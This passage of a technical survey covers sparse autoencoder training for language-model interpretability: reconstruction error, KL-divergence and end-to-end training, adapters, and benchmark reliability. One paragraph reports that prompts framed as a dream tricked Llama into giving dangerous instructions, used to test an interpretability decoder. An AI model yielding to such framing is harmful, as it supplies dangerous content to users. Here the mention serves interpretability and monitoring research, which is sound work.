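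Marks and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, on tasks that require matching a verb to its subject. Their SAE errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. To test a set of nodes, they set every other node to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas with neurons as the nodes, it took about 1,500 to account for half. But some of the fewer than 100 nodes represented SAE errors, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Removing those for attention layers and MLPs (the other main component of each layer) did less harm, perhaps because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed. The test removes errors at several layers at once, so it does more damage than inserting a single SAE would.

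Braun and colleagues suggest that effects pass through the error because SAEs use latents on features that matter little to the output. The experiments only partly support this. Marks and colleagues also eliminated the model's performance on the verb task by removing a few latents while leaving every error in place. The model seems to need the errors to work normally, but they don't carry enough information about the subject for the model to choose the verb from them alone.

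A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn to use gender instead of profession. They then removed 55 latents that a person had judged unrelated to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Most of the gender information the classifier used must have passed through latents. But gender and grammatical number are both very common in text, so a dictionary trained on squared error should represent them well.

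Marks and colleagues also noticed that a smaller share of the total effect passed through error nodes when the SAEs were better, and proposed this share as a possible measure of SAE quality. Comparing error nodes with latents needs some care, because an error node contains everything the dictionary missed at one position, while a latent is a single direction.

### What the error consists of

If reconstruction errors were mostly features that the dictionary had not yet learned, a wider dictionary would steadily remove them. Engels and colleagues tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation, and checked it on held-out activations. If an SAE misses a feature, the error contains that feature's direction, and a linear map should be able to recover the feature from the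 activation, at least when the feature overlaps little with others.

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. At the middle layers, as the dictionaries grew wider with the same number of active latents, the explained part of the error shrank while the unexplained part stayed about the same size. At other layers, the unexplained part decreased somewhat. The published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes that some of the error is "introduced" by the SAE and does not come from missing features.

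To check whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the rest left 59%. The first SAE's latents were also easier to interpret, by about five percentage points. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Even the predictable part was hard to reconstruct, so that part is probably not just a short list of missing features.

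To compare how the two parts of the error affect the model's output, Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately, ran the rest of Gemma 2 9B, and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy loss went away. The improvement was roughly proportional to the size of the restored part, perhaps slightly more for the predictable part. This is the best evidence in favour of squared error as a guide to effects on the output. But each part mixes many directions, and the result is an average over tokens, so a single feature could have an effect far out of proportion to its size without changing the result.

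Wider dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. The size of a small SAE's error on a token was a good predictor of a larger SAE's error on the same token. Adding latents reduces the error on these tokens, but they remain difficult to reconstruct.

### Tests on practical tasks

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

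A detector that uses latents can do worse than a linear probe because the reconstruction lost the information, or because the information is spread over many latents or mixed with other things in a way that generalizes badly. Comparing their performance doesn't show which explanation is right. Training the same probe on the reconstruction and on the error would be a more direct test. If the probe worked on the error but not on the reconstruction, it would be using information the dictionary had dropped.

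In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks, including detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, though they don't rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they note that newer SAE designs had improved both reconstruction and cross-entropy at the same sparsity, and warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. If so, preserving the model's output on ordinary text isn't enough either. A feature for harmful intent could be useful to a person monitoring the model even if it rarely has much effect on the next token.

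### Averages and rare mechanisms

None of these experiments isolates a mechanism that fires very rarely. The verb task comes up in almost every sentence, and the other comparisons average over ordinary text. Gurnee checked whether SAEs did particularly badly on uncommon tokens and found no correlation, but a rare mechanism may depend on an unusual combination of common words.

Feature C, the invented feature that fires once in 100 million tokens, would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the 2 million tokens used by Gurnee and by Lee and Heimersheim, and about a 0.25% chance of appearing in the sample that Engels and colleagues used. Suppose that leaving C out changed the model's output by 5 nats each time it fired, enough to turn a confident prediction into a quite different one. Averaged over all text, the change would be $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per token. The ordinary SAE that Braun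 and colleagues examined raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.145, roughly three million times as much, so a test of this kind would give practically the same score whether or not the dictionary contained C.

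## How does end-to-end training with a KL loss work, and what did it change?

If a dictionary's errors matter only because they change the model's output, one remedy is to train the dictionary to preserve that output. Braun and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of SAE on the same model. The ordinary kind, which they call local, learns to reconstruct the activation. A KL-only SAE learns to preserve the model's predictions without having to reconstruct the activation. A KL-plus-downstream SAE learns to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers.

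### Training on the output

To train a KL-only SAE, the researchers insert its reconstruction into the model, as in the tests described earlier, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities, $\hat{y}$, with the original ones, $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-only}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The sparsity penalty is the same as before, but the squared error is gone.

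The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the SAE. Otherwise the model could adapt to the dictionary, and the dictionary would describe a different model from the one being studied. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) presented a forerunner of this method in *Codebook Features*. They replaced a language model's activations with sums of a few vectors from a learned list, then fine-tuned the model itself, mainly on its original next-token loss, until it worked well under that restriction. In preliminary experiments, performance was significantly worse when they froze the model and trained the list on reconstruction alone.

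The earlier two-direction example shows what the KL loss changes. Suppose the model chooses between "yes" and "no", and the log odds of "yes" are twice the second coordinate. The activation (10, 1) then gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. A dictionary with room for only one direction can return either (10, 0) or (0, 1). The squared error is 1 for (10, 0) and 100 for (0, 1), so reconstruction training keeps the first coordinate. But (10, 0) lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, while (0, 1) leaves it at 0.88. KL training therefore keeps the second coordinate.

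For a small reconstruction error $\epsilon$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top F\,\epsilon$$

where $F$ is a matrix recording how strongly the output responds to a change in each direction. Squared error is $\epsilon^\top \epsilon$, which gives every direction the same weight. In the example, $F$ has a 0 for the first coordinate and about 0.42 for the second, so an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate costs about 0.002 nats and an error in the first costs nothing. $F$ also depends on the input, so a direction can matter a great deal on one token and not at all on another. This supplies something like the importance weight that a reconstruction loss lacks, although the loss is still an average over tokens and so still shrinks with a feature's firing frequency.

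### Why matching the output is not enough

In the same example, a dictionary could return (0, 1), (10, 1) or (−300, 1), and the KL divergence would be zero each time. The loss doesn't constrain the first coordinate, so two training runs could learn quite different directions. One might learn a latent that points along (3, 1) and another a latent that points along (−5, 1). These directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.87, but both can give a KL divergence of zero.

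A more serious possibility is that the dictionary produces the right output through a mechanism the original model doesn't use. Suppose a later layer also raises the probability of "yes" when a third coordinate is large, though in the original model that coordinate is always near zero on such inputs. The dictionary could leave the second coordinate at zero and write to the third instead. The predictions would match, but anyone studying the dictionary would get a false account of how the original model reaches its answer.

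Braun and colleagues added a term to make this less likely. If the SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at a later layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation there with the SAE in place, and $\beta$ is the weight on the difference between them. In the example, writing to the wrong coordinate would now raise the loss, because it would change the later activations.

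The loss has no reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop parts of the activation that have no later effect. But each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream, so much of what the SAE drops is also missing from later activations, and the new term penalizes this. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may therefore encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

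### Fewer latents for the same performance

The main experiments used GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the activation's 768 dimensions, and was trained on about 410 million tokens (400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens) from a public collection of web text. The researchers trained each kind of SAE with a range of sparsity penalties, then picked ones that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

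| Layer | Kind of SAE | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | KL-only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | KL-plus-downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | KL-plus-downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | KL-only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
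| 10 | KL-plus-downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the KL-only SAE raised the loss about as much as the local SAE while using only 40% as many active latents per token. The KL-plus-downstream SAE used about half as many as the local SAE and raised the loss slightly less. The SAEs are less closely matched at layer 10, where both SAEs trained on the output raised the loss more than the local one.

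The result is the same for SAEs with similar L0. At layer 6, a local SAE with 42.8 active latents raised the loss by 0.228, a KL-only SAE with 39.7 raised it by 0.099, and a KL-plus-downstream SAE with 36.8 raised it by 0.124. For L0 values from 50 to 300, both end-to-end kinds raised the loss less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The KL-only SAEs also did better on a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

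The comparison was fair to the local SAEs. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and most training settings to suit local SAEs, then used the same settings for the other two kinds. They also tried giving local SAEs more latents (76,800) and, separately, twice as much data, but neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and loss.

The number of live latents is weaker evidence, because raising the learning rate reduces it for every kind of SAE with little effect on the trade-off between L0 and loss. The average gradient size during training also differed among the three SAEs at layer 6, at 0.12 for the local SAE, 0.59 for the KL-only one and 3.27 for the KL-plus-downstream one. The SAEs with larger gradients had fewer live latents, so part of the difference may come from the optimizer rather than from what each loss rewards.

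The dictionaries also divide up the text differently. Local SAEs have more latents that point in nearly the same direction as another latent, a sign that one feature has split into several. At layer 6, the KL-plus-downstream SAE has latents that fire on "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE has separate ones for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". But in a region of latents that mostly fire on the marker between documents, the KL-plus-downstream SAE has 48 latents and the local SAE has 2. Perhaps the KL-plus-downstream SAE uses more latents there because a model has to stop using the preceding text when it reads the marker.

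### What the improvement cost

Training on the output is slower than local training because every step runs the later layers and backpropagates through them. At layer 6, the local SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes on one GPU and the KL-only SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes. The ratio of KL-only to local training time ranged from about 3.3 at layer 2, which has most of the model after it, to about 1.9 at layer 10. Adding the downstream term took only a few more minutes, since the later activations have to be computed anyway. In slides on the work, Braun and colleagues give 2.5 times as a general figure for training from scratch. Fine-tuning a trained local SAE with a KL loss might avoid most of the extra time.

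The latents of KL-only SAEs also depended on the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights and the choice of training text. Two KL-only SAEs trained with different seeds had quite different latents, although they scored about the same on L0 and loss. Two local SAEs trained with different seeds had similar latents, as did two KL-plus-downstream SAEs.

This could be harmless if only the decoder directions differed, as with (3, 1) and (−5, 1) above. The latents might still fire on the same tokens, which researchers use to interpret them. A commenter on Apollo Research's Alignment Forum summary of the paper raised this possibility and tested it by measuring the overlap between the tokens on which matching latents fired. The overlap across seeds was much lower for KL-only SAEs, so their latents do pick out different things. The check was informal, but it used the paper's own SAEs.

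The KL-only SAE's large errors in later layers motivated the downstream term, which reduced them to about the local SAE's level. Some of the KL-only error is only scale. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so an activation that is too short but points the right way has almost the same effect on the next layer. At layer 10, the reconstructions after the first token averaged 91% of the original length for the local SAE, 32% for the KL-plus-downstream SAE and 15% for the KL-only SAE. The shrinkage isn't entirely harmless, because whatever later layers add to the stream then counts for more relative to what was there before. Even after correcting for length, the SAEs trained on the output reconstructed the direction of the activation less well than the local one.

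Finally, latents that help the model's predictions might be harder for people to understand. To check, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo five passages on which a latent fired strongly and asked it to explain the latent. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The latent's score was the accuracy of these predictions. They scored about 200 latents from each SAE.

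Among SAEs with similar L0, KL-plus-downstream latents scored the same as local ones, to within the uncertainty. Among SAEs with similar loss increases, they scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The published comparison covers only the KL-plus-downstream SAEs, so it doesn't show whether KL-only latents are equally easy to understand. The test also uses only passages where a latent fires strongly, and an explanation that fits those may be wrong about weaker activations.

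### The direction before layer 10

The best example of reconstruction training wasting latents involves the high-variance direction before layer 10 that the model barely uses after the first token. Braun and colleagues mapped the latents of the local and KL-plus-downstream SAEs using UMAP, which places similar items close together. One region held the 593 local latents that point partly away from this direction, and only 2 latents from the other SAE. Some of the 593 made sense individually, but they shared no theme apart from this geometry.

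Activations have huge outliers along this direction at the first token and smaller ones at markers between documents. The KL-plus-downstream SAE reconstructed this component almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between the original and reconstructed values. At other positions, its correlation was only 0.262, while the local SAE still reconstructed the component well.

In the replacement test described earlier, the researchers changed each activation after the first token as follows:

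$$a_i \leftarrow a_i - P a_i + P a'_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $a'_j$ is an activation from another passage, and $P$ is the projection onto the direction. Neither activation is from a first token. If the component along the direction was 40 in the original and 25 in the other passage, it becomes 25 and the rest of the activation stays the same. The resulting KL divergence is 0.01, which is small compared with the 0.122 increase in the model's loss from inserting the local SAE at this layer.

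The local SAE still used latents to represent this component, because its loss counts that variance like any other. The KL-plus-downstream SAE represented the component only at the first token, where it matters, and so learned a cleaner dictionary.

It is harder to tell how many latents were wasted. The 593 are about 2% of the local SAE's live latents, and since each points only partly away from the direction, many probably also do something else. The weight on the downstream term was 50 times smaller at layer 10 than at layers 2 and 6, and a larger weight might have made the KL-plus-downstream SAE reconstruct the component everywhere, since errors in the residual stream carry over to later layers.

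### Optimizing the yardstick

Before anyone trained SAEs on KL divergence, researchers judged them by the increase in cross-entropy loss. The two are closely related, so an SAE trained on one will naturally score well on the other. Braun and colleagues consider whether their method is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it.

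They answer that an explanation of a network should account for what the network does. An explanation that accounts for more of the network's performance is better in that respect, so there is nothing wrong with optimizing performance directly. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the comparison with local SAEs was rigged. A local SAE that needs twice as many latents to preserve the same predictions is a worse account of those predictions, regardless of why that measure was chosen.

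However, the reply doesn't help anyone choose between two dictionaries that preserve the output equally well but have different latents, as happened with the KL-only SAEs. At most one of them can be the correct list of the model's features, if there is such a list. The evidence that the downstream term helps is better, because it comes from interpretability scores and agreement between seeds, which none of the losses directly optimize.

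### Several dictionaries at once

Later work shows how dictionaries trained together on a model's output can learn to make up for errors. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained the transcoders on the KL divergence at the model's output. Each transcoder read either the original model's activation or one that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it.

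The increases in cross-entropy loss depended a great deal on which input a transcoder had trained on, so not every transcoder did the same computation as its MLP.

| Trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and without those errors the compensation did harm. This doesn't apply directly to the SAEs on GPT-2 small, where a single dictionary always received the original activation. But it supports the concern that motivated the downstream term, since a low KL divergence can come from a computation that differs from the model's own.

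Bushnaq and colleagues also compared transcoders trained with different random seeds. They matched each latent with the most similar one from the other run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.44 for transcoders trained on the output and 0.81 for those trained on reconstruction. The team is cautious about this result because a network may have many equally good decompositions, and a correct method could then find a different one each time. In another test, a language model had to pick the one passage that didn't activate a latent. Transcoders trained on the output scored lower than both transcoders trained on reconstruction and the team's own method of decomposing the model's weights, which scored about the same as each other. The team has an interest in its own method doing well, but no obvious reason to favour reconstruction over KL training in the transcoders.

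A different set of losses seems to prevent this kind of compensation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studied how training a model to reason at length changes it. Hu, Ward and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the original model's MLP and added a transcoder with 8,192 latents to supply the difference between the two MLPs. The loss combined the KL divergence at the output, the squared error at every layer, a sparsity penalty and what they call a bridging loss.

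The bridging loss takes the activation after each layer of one model, runs it through the remaining layers of the other, in both directions, and penalizes any change in the final output. A transcoder that relies on later transcoders to fix its errors does badly, because the reasoning model's real layers won't fix them. The bridging loss covers only combinations with a single switch between the two models, out of the $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways to choose a real or a replacement layer at each position. Hu and colleagues describe it as an extension of end-to-end SAE training to many layers.

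When they left out the bridging loss, the squared error at each layer stayed low, but replacing only some of the layers changed the output considerably more. With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them. So without it, a KL loss and a reconstruction loss at every layer weren't enough to make the reconstructed layers interchangeable with the real ones. This is a reason for caution about the downstream term in Braun and colleagues' method, which is also a squared error on activations.

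The full replacement's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens, depending on how many latents were active. For the reasoning model with the original MLPs and no transcoders, the figure was 28.5%. The replacements also typically recovered 50 to 90% of the reasoning model's improvement on mathematics and science benchmarks. The transcoders needed at most about 10 active latents per token in each layer, but their task was easier than a normal dictionary's because the original MLP still did most of the computation.

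### Training a dictionary to predict text

Some newer systems train a sparse dictionary on text and drop the requirement that its output pass through the model being studied. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses each step of a written chain of reasoning into a sparse vector. A decoder must then reproduce the step from the vector and the earlier steps, so the vector only needs to carry what the new step adds. On one set of school mathematics problems, a classifier using these vectors was 79 to 81% accurate at judging whether a step was correct, compared with 72 to 74% for ordinary SAE latents. On a harder set, the ordinary latents did slightly better.

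In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a more ambitious system that answers questions about a model in plain language. Its encoder, much like an SAE's, reads activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, and keeps only the 16 largest of its 32,768 latents active on each token. A second language model, the decoder, receives only these sparse latents. It starts as a copy of Llama, and training makes small adjustments to its weights.

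The system first trains on web text cut into pieces of 48 tokens. Llama reads the first 32, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16 of those, and the decoder has to predict the 16 tokens that follow. If those tokens are $s_1$ to $s_{16}$ and $E(a)$ stands for the compressed activations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, E(a)\big)$$

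An additional term nudges inactive latents towards the current activation. Without it, nearly a third of the latents died over a run of 72 million tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the person is married. The encoder never sees the questions, so its latents have to be useful for answering many of them.

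One test used prompts that tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, then asked what Llama was thinking about. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the system mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time. Llama itself, when asked directly, mentioned it less than 30% of the time, as did a similar decoder trained without the sparse step. On another trick, removing the sparse step at test time more than tripled the system's success rate, so the latents were leaving out something relevant.

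In Braun and colleagues' method, the original model's layers turn the reconstruction into a prediction, so a latent helps only if those layers respond to it. With this objective, a separate decoder makes the prediction, so the encoder is rewarded for passing on any information in Llama's activations that helps predict the text, even if Llama ignores it. The latents are therefore a guide to what the activations contain, but only indirect evidence of what Llama does with that information.

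Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs and KL-only SAEs on the same activations. They scored each dictionary on how well its latents' activity could be predicted from written explanations, and on whether each user attribute on a list could be identified by a single latent. The ordinary SAEs improved substantially when they had 50 active latents instead of 16. The KL-trained ones improved less and levelled off at around 72 million tokens, and they got worse at identifying user attributes as the training data grew. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective may be too easy to satisfy, so its training signal stops being useful sooner. They also injected concepts such as "oceans" into Llama's activations and looked at the 16 latents that best matched each one. The ordinary SAE's latents were directly relevant more often than the new system's, and they conclude that ordinary SAEs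 may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

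## Does KL training find new features or correct existing ones?

End-to-end training might improve a model's predictions because it finds features that reconstruction training misses. Or reconstruction training might find nearly the same features, but with a systematic error that a little KL training removes. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, compared training on squared error and KL divergence throughout with training on squared error and adding KL divergence only at the end.

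### A short KL stage

Karvonen wanted to save compute. Researchers usually run the language model only as far as the layer they need, shuffle the activations, and train several SAEs on them at once. KL training rules out all of this, because every SAE needs its own passes through the whole model on unbroken text. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute. The extra passes multiply the compute by 4, running the whole model instead of half of it by 2, and not being able to share activations by 6.

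In Karvonen's recipe, the SAE trains on squared error for most of the run and on a mixture of both losses for the last 25 million tokens. The mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and training recalculates $\alpha$ on every batch. For example, if the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and the two terms are equal. The total is then 2, the same as the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the earlier training still has about the right strength. Karvonen saw ratios from 50 to 1,000 between the two losses, depending on the model and layer, which makes a fixed weight hard to choose.

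The gradient calculation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out and only the squared error would remain. With $\alpha$ held constant, reducing the KL divergence by 1% lowers the loss by as much as reducing the squared error by 1%.

This squared error is measured at the SAE's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues measured it at later layers. Dropping the own-layer error from the training loss barely changed the model's loss on held-out text but made the error itself significantly worse.

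Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens, and one with 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M. The short KL stage removed 20 to 50% of the cross-entropy gap, the increase in the model's loss from inserting the SAE. On Gemma, with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the short KL stage matched or beat training on both losses throughout and took about half the time. Karvonen expects time savings of more than 90% when researchers can share activations between SAEs or work with larger models.

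With only 20 active latents, the short stage did worse than full end-to-end training, and the loss was still falling when it ended. Karvonen suggests that such sparse SAEs need more data or a different learning rate. Alternatively, the choice of what to represent may matter more when a dictionary can use only 20 latents, and a brief adjustment may not be enough to change it. At 160 active latents, training on squared error alone was about as good as end-to-end training, or slightly better.

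### Evidence for a simple correction

Suppose the dictionary in the earlier two-direction example has learned both directions but always shrinks the second coordinate to 60% of its true value, returning (10, 0.6) for the activation (10, 1). The probability of "yes" falls from 0.88 to 0.77. Multiplying the second coordinate by 1.67 would fix this on every token without changing the latents. But if the dictionary returns (10, 0), rescaling cannot restore the second coordinate. An adjustment after the SAE could recover it only by estimating it from other latents that tend to be active at the same time.

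Karvonen ran this kind of test on a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B. An adapter is a small trainable component added to a network whose other weights stay frozen. One of Karvonen's adapters changed the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to

$$\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices, so the correction can use only a few directions. Another was a small two-layer network. Each one, trained after the SAE, achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE.

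Karvonen also restricted how the SAE's own weights could change. A rank-2 update adds the product of two matrices whose shared dimension is 2. In the decoder, it can shift every latent's direction, but only by combinations of the same two directions. For 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, that leaves about 136,000 parameters to train instead of 151 million, too few to give thousands of latents new directions of their own. Yet a rank-2 update achieved more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

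Training an adapter on top of an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further gain, which suggests that the two methods were fixing the same error. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an "easily correctable" source of error, but does not identify it.

This shows that a large part of the gain is simple, but the rest may not be. The adapters' 60% could lie entirely within the gain from fine-tuning, and the remaining 40% could come from changes to what the latents represent. The weight changes during fine-tuning are weak evidence that it mostly adjusted the output of existing latents. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, the decoder changed more than the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. In the fourth, a ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents, the encoder changed more.

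In a later experiment, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned only the decoder of an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B that works on whichever layer most influences the prediction for each token. Training on squared error and KL divergence reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98 on the paper's scale, although the same latents fired with the same values. But the starting figure was unusually high, since an ordinary TopK SAE scored 109. Mixing activations from several layers may have created errors that an ordinary SAE doesn't have, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary SAEs.

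### Adapting the model to the dictionary

The clearest evidence that predictions can improve without new features comes from training the model while keeping the dictionary fixed. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a frozen SAE into a model and then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each of the model's frozen weight matrices. They trained these added matrices to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

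For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, only the layers after the SAE were adapted, so the dictionary received exactly the same activations as before and every latent fired on the same tokens with the same value. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. This range overlaps heavily with the 20 to 50% that Karvonen obtained by changing the dictionary. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers, so most of the improvement came before the error could spread.

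In Karvonen's direct comparison on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only those after the SAE, so updating the dictionary does help. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra gain comes from recovering information the SAE dropped or from more freedom to correct its output.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues' adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached 2.67, compared with 2.70 for the adapted model. The end-to-end SAEs were still improving after more than a week, so their final advantage might have been larger. This is some evidence that end-to-end training can find something that a quick correction cannot.

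Adaptation raised the cross-entropy loss on 37% of tokens. Some of this is expected, since the training target was the original model's predictions, which can be worse than the damaged model's on a particular token. Most of the overall improvement came from changes of about 0.01 to 1 nat spread over many tokens. An error common to many tokens would produce this pattern, and correcting it would not necessarily help with a rare mechanism. Feature C, which fires once in 100 million tokens, would probably not fire at all in a KL stage of 15 or 25 million tokens.

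Adapting the model means that the researcher ends up studying a slightly different one. Chen and colleagues reply that inserting an SAE already changes the model's behaviour, and that their method brings it closer to the original. They also checked whether the adapted model reached the right predictions by a different path. On 500,000 tokens, activations in layers after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been before adaptation. This answers a concern about the KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues, which preserved the output but produced large errors in later layers.

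### Scores on practical tests

If KL training only corrects the output of existing latents, scores that depend on the latents themselves should hardly change. If it finds better features, the scores should improve. Karvonen used SAEBench, a public collection of tests, several of which start from concepts that a person has labelled:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on one or a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept, such as the language of a text.
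- RAVEL changes latents to alter one fact in the model's answers, such as the country a city is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, removes the latents linked to the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias goes away.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents linked to one class and checks that a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes don't.
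- Absorption measures how often a latent for a general property fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over, as when a latent for words starting with "s" is silent on "snake".
- Unlearning measures whether removing latents takes away chosen knowledge and leaves the rest.

Karvonen fine-tuned existing Gemma-2-2B SAEs on 15 million tokens and separately tested TopK SAEs trained end to end from scratch. The table lists the main changes compared with training on squared error.

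| SAE | Scored higher on | Scored lower on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK, fine-tuned | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |
| End to end from scratch | | RAVEL, absorption, SCR, TPP |

The changes for fine-tuned TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent. ReLU SAEs changed more, perhaps because they start with worse reconstructions and because KL training could partly undo the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty. The SAEs trained end to end had cross-entropy scores similar to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on four of the tests.

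A later audit of SAEBench, David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, undermines much of this table. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with how well the SAE's directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

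With those two tests excluded, fine-tuning improved ReLU SAEs on sparse probing and RAVEL but made TopK SAEs worse on RAVEL and unlearning. End-to-end training from scratch made SAEs worse on RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL is probably the most useful of the remaining tests, because rerunning it on the same SAE gave nearly the same main score, and a difference of 0.004 was enough to distinguish two single runs. But Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, since it needs a real language model, and he did not audit absorption or unlearning.

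After Chen and colleagues adapted all of Gemma-2-2B's layers to a TopK SAE, the accuracy of a probe on a single latent rose by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760. Chanin's reruns of a different SAE at the same layer suggest that a difference below 0.035 could be chance. The automated interpretability score, from a test like the one Braun and colleagues used, went from 0.832 to 0.830, well within the noise. Chen and colleagues' largest gains were on SCR and TPP.

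### Truer features or a different route?

Karvonen raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs score lower because they describe the model better. Latents score well on the tests when they match concepts people have names for, and the model's own features may be more entangled than those concepts. A dictionary that copied the model's features faithfully could then do badly at isolating "the country a city is in", because the model doesn't isolate it either.

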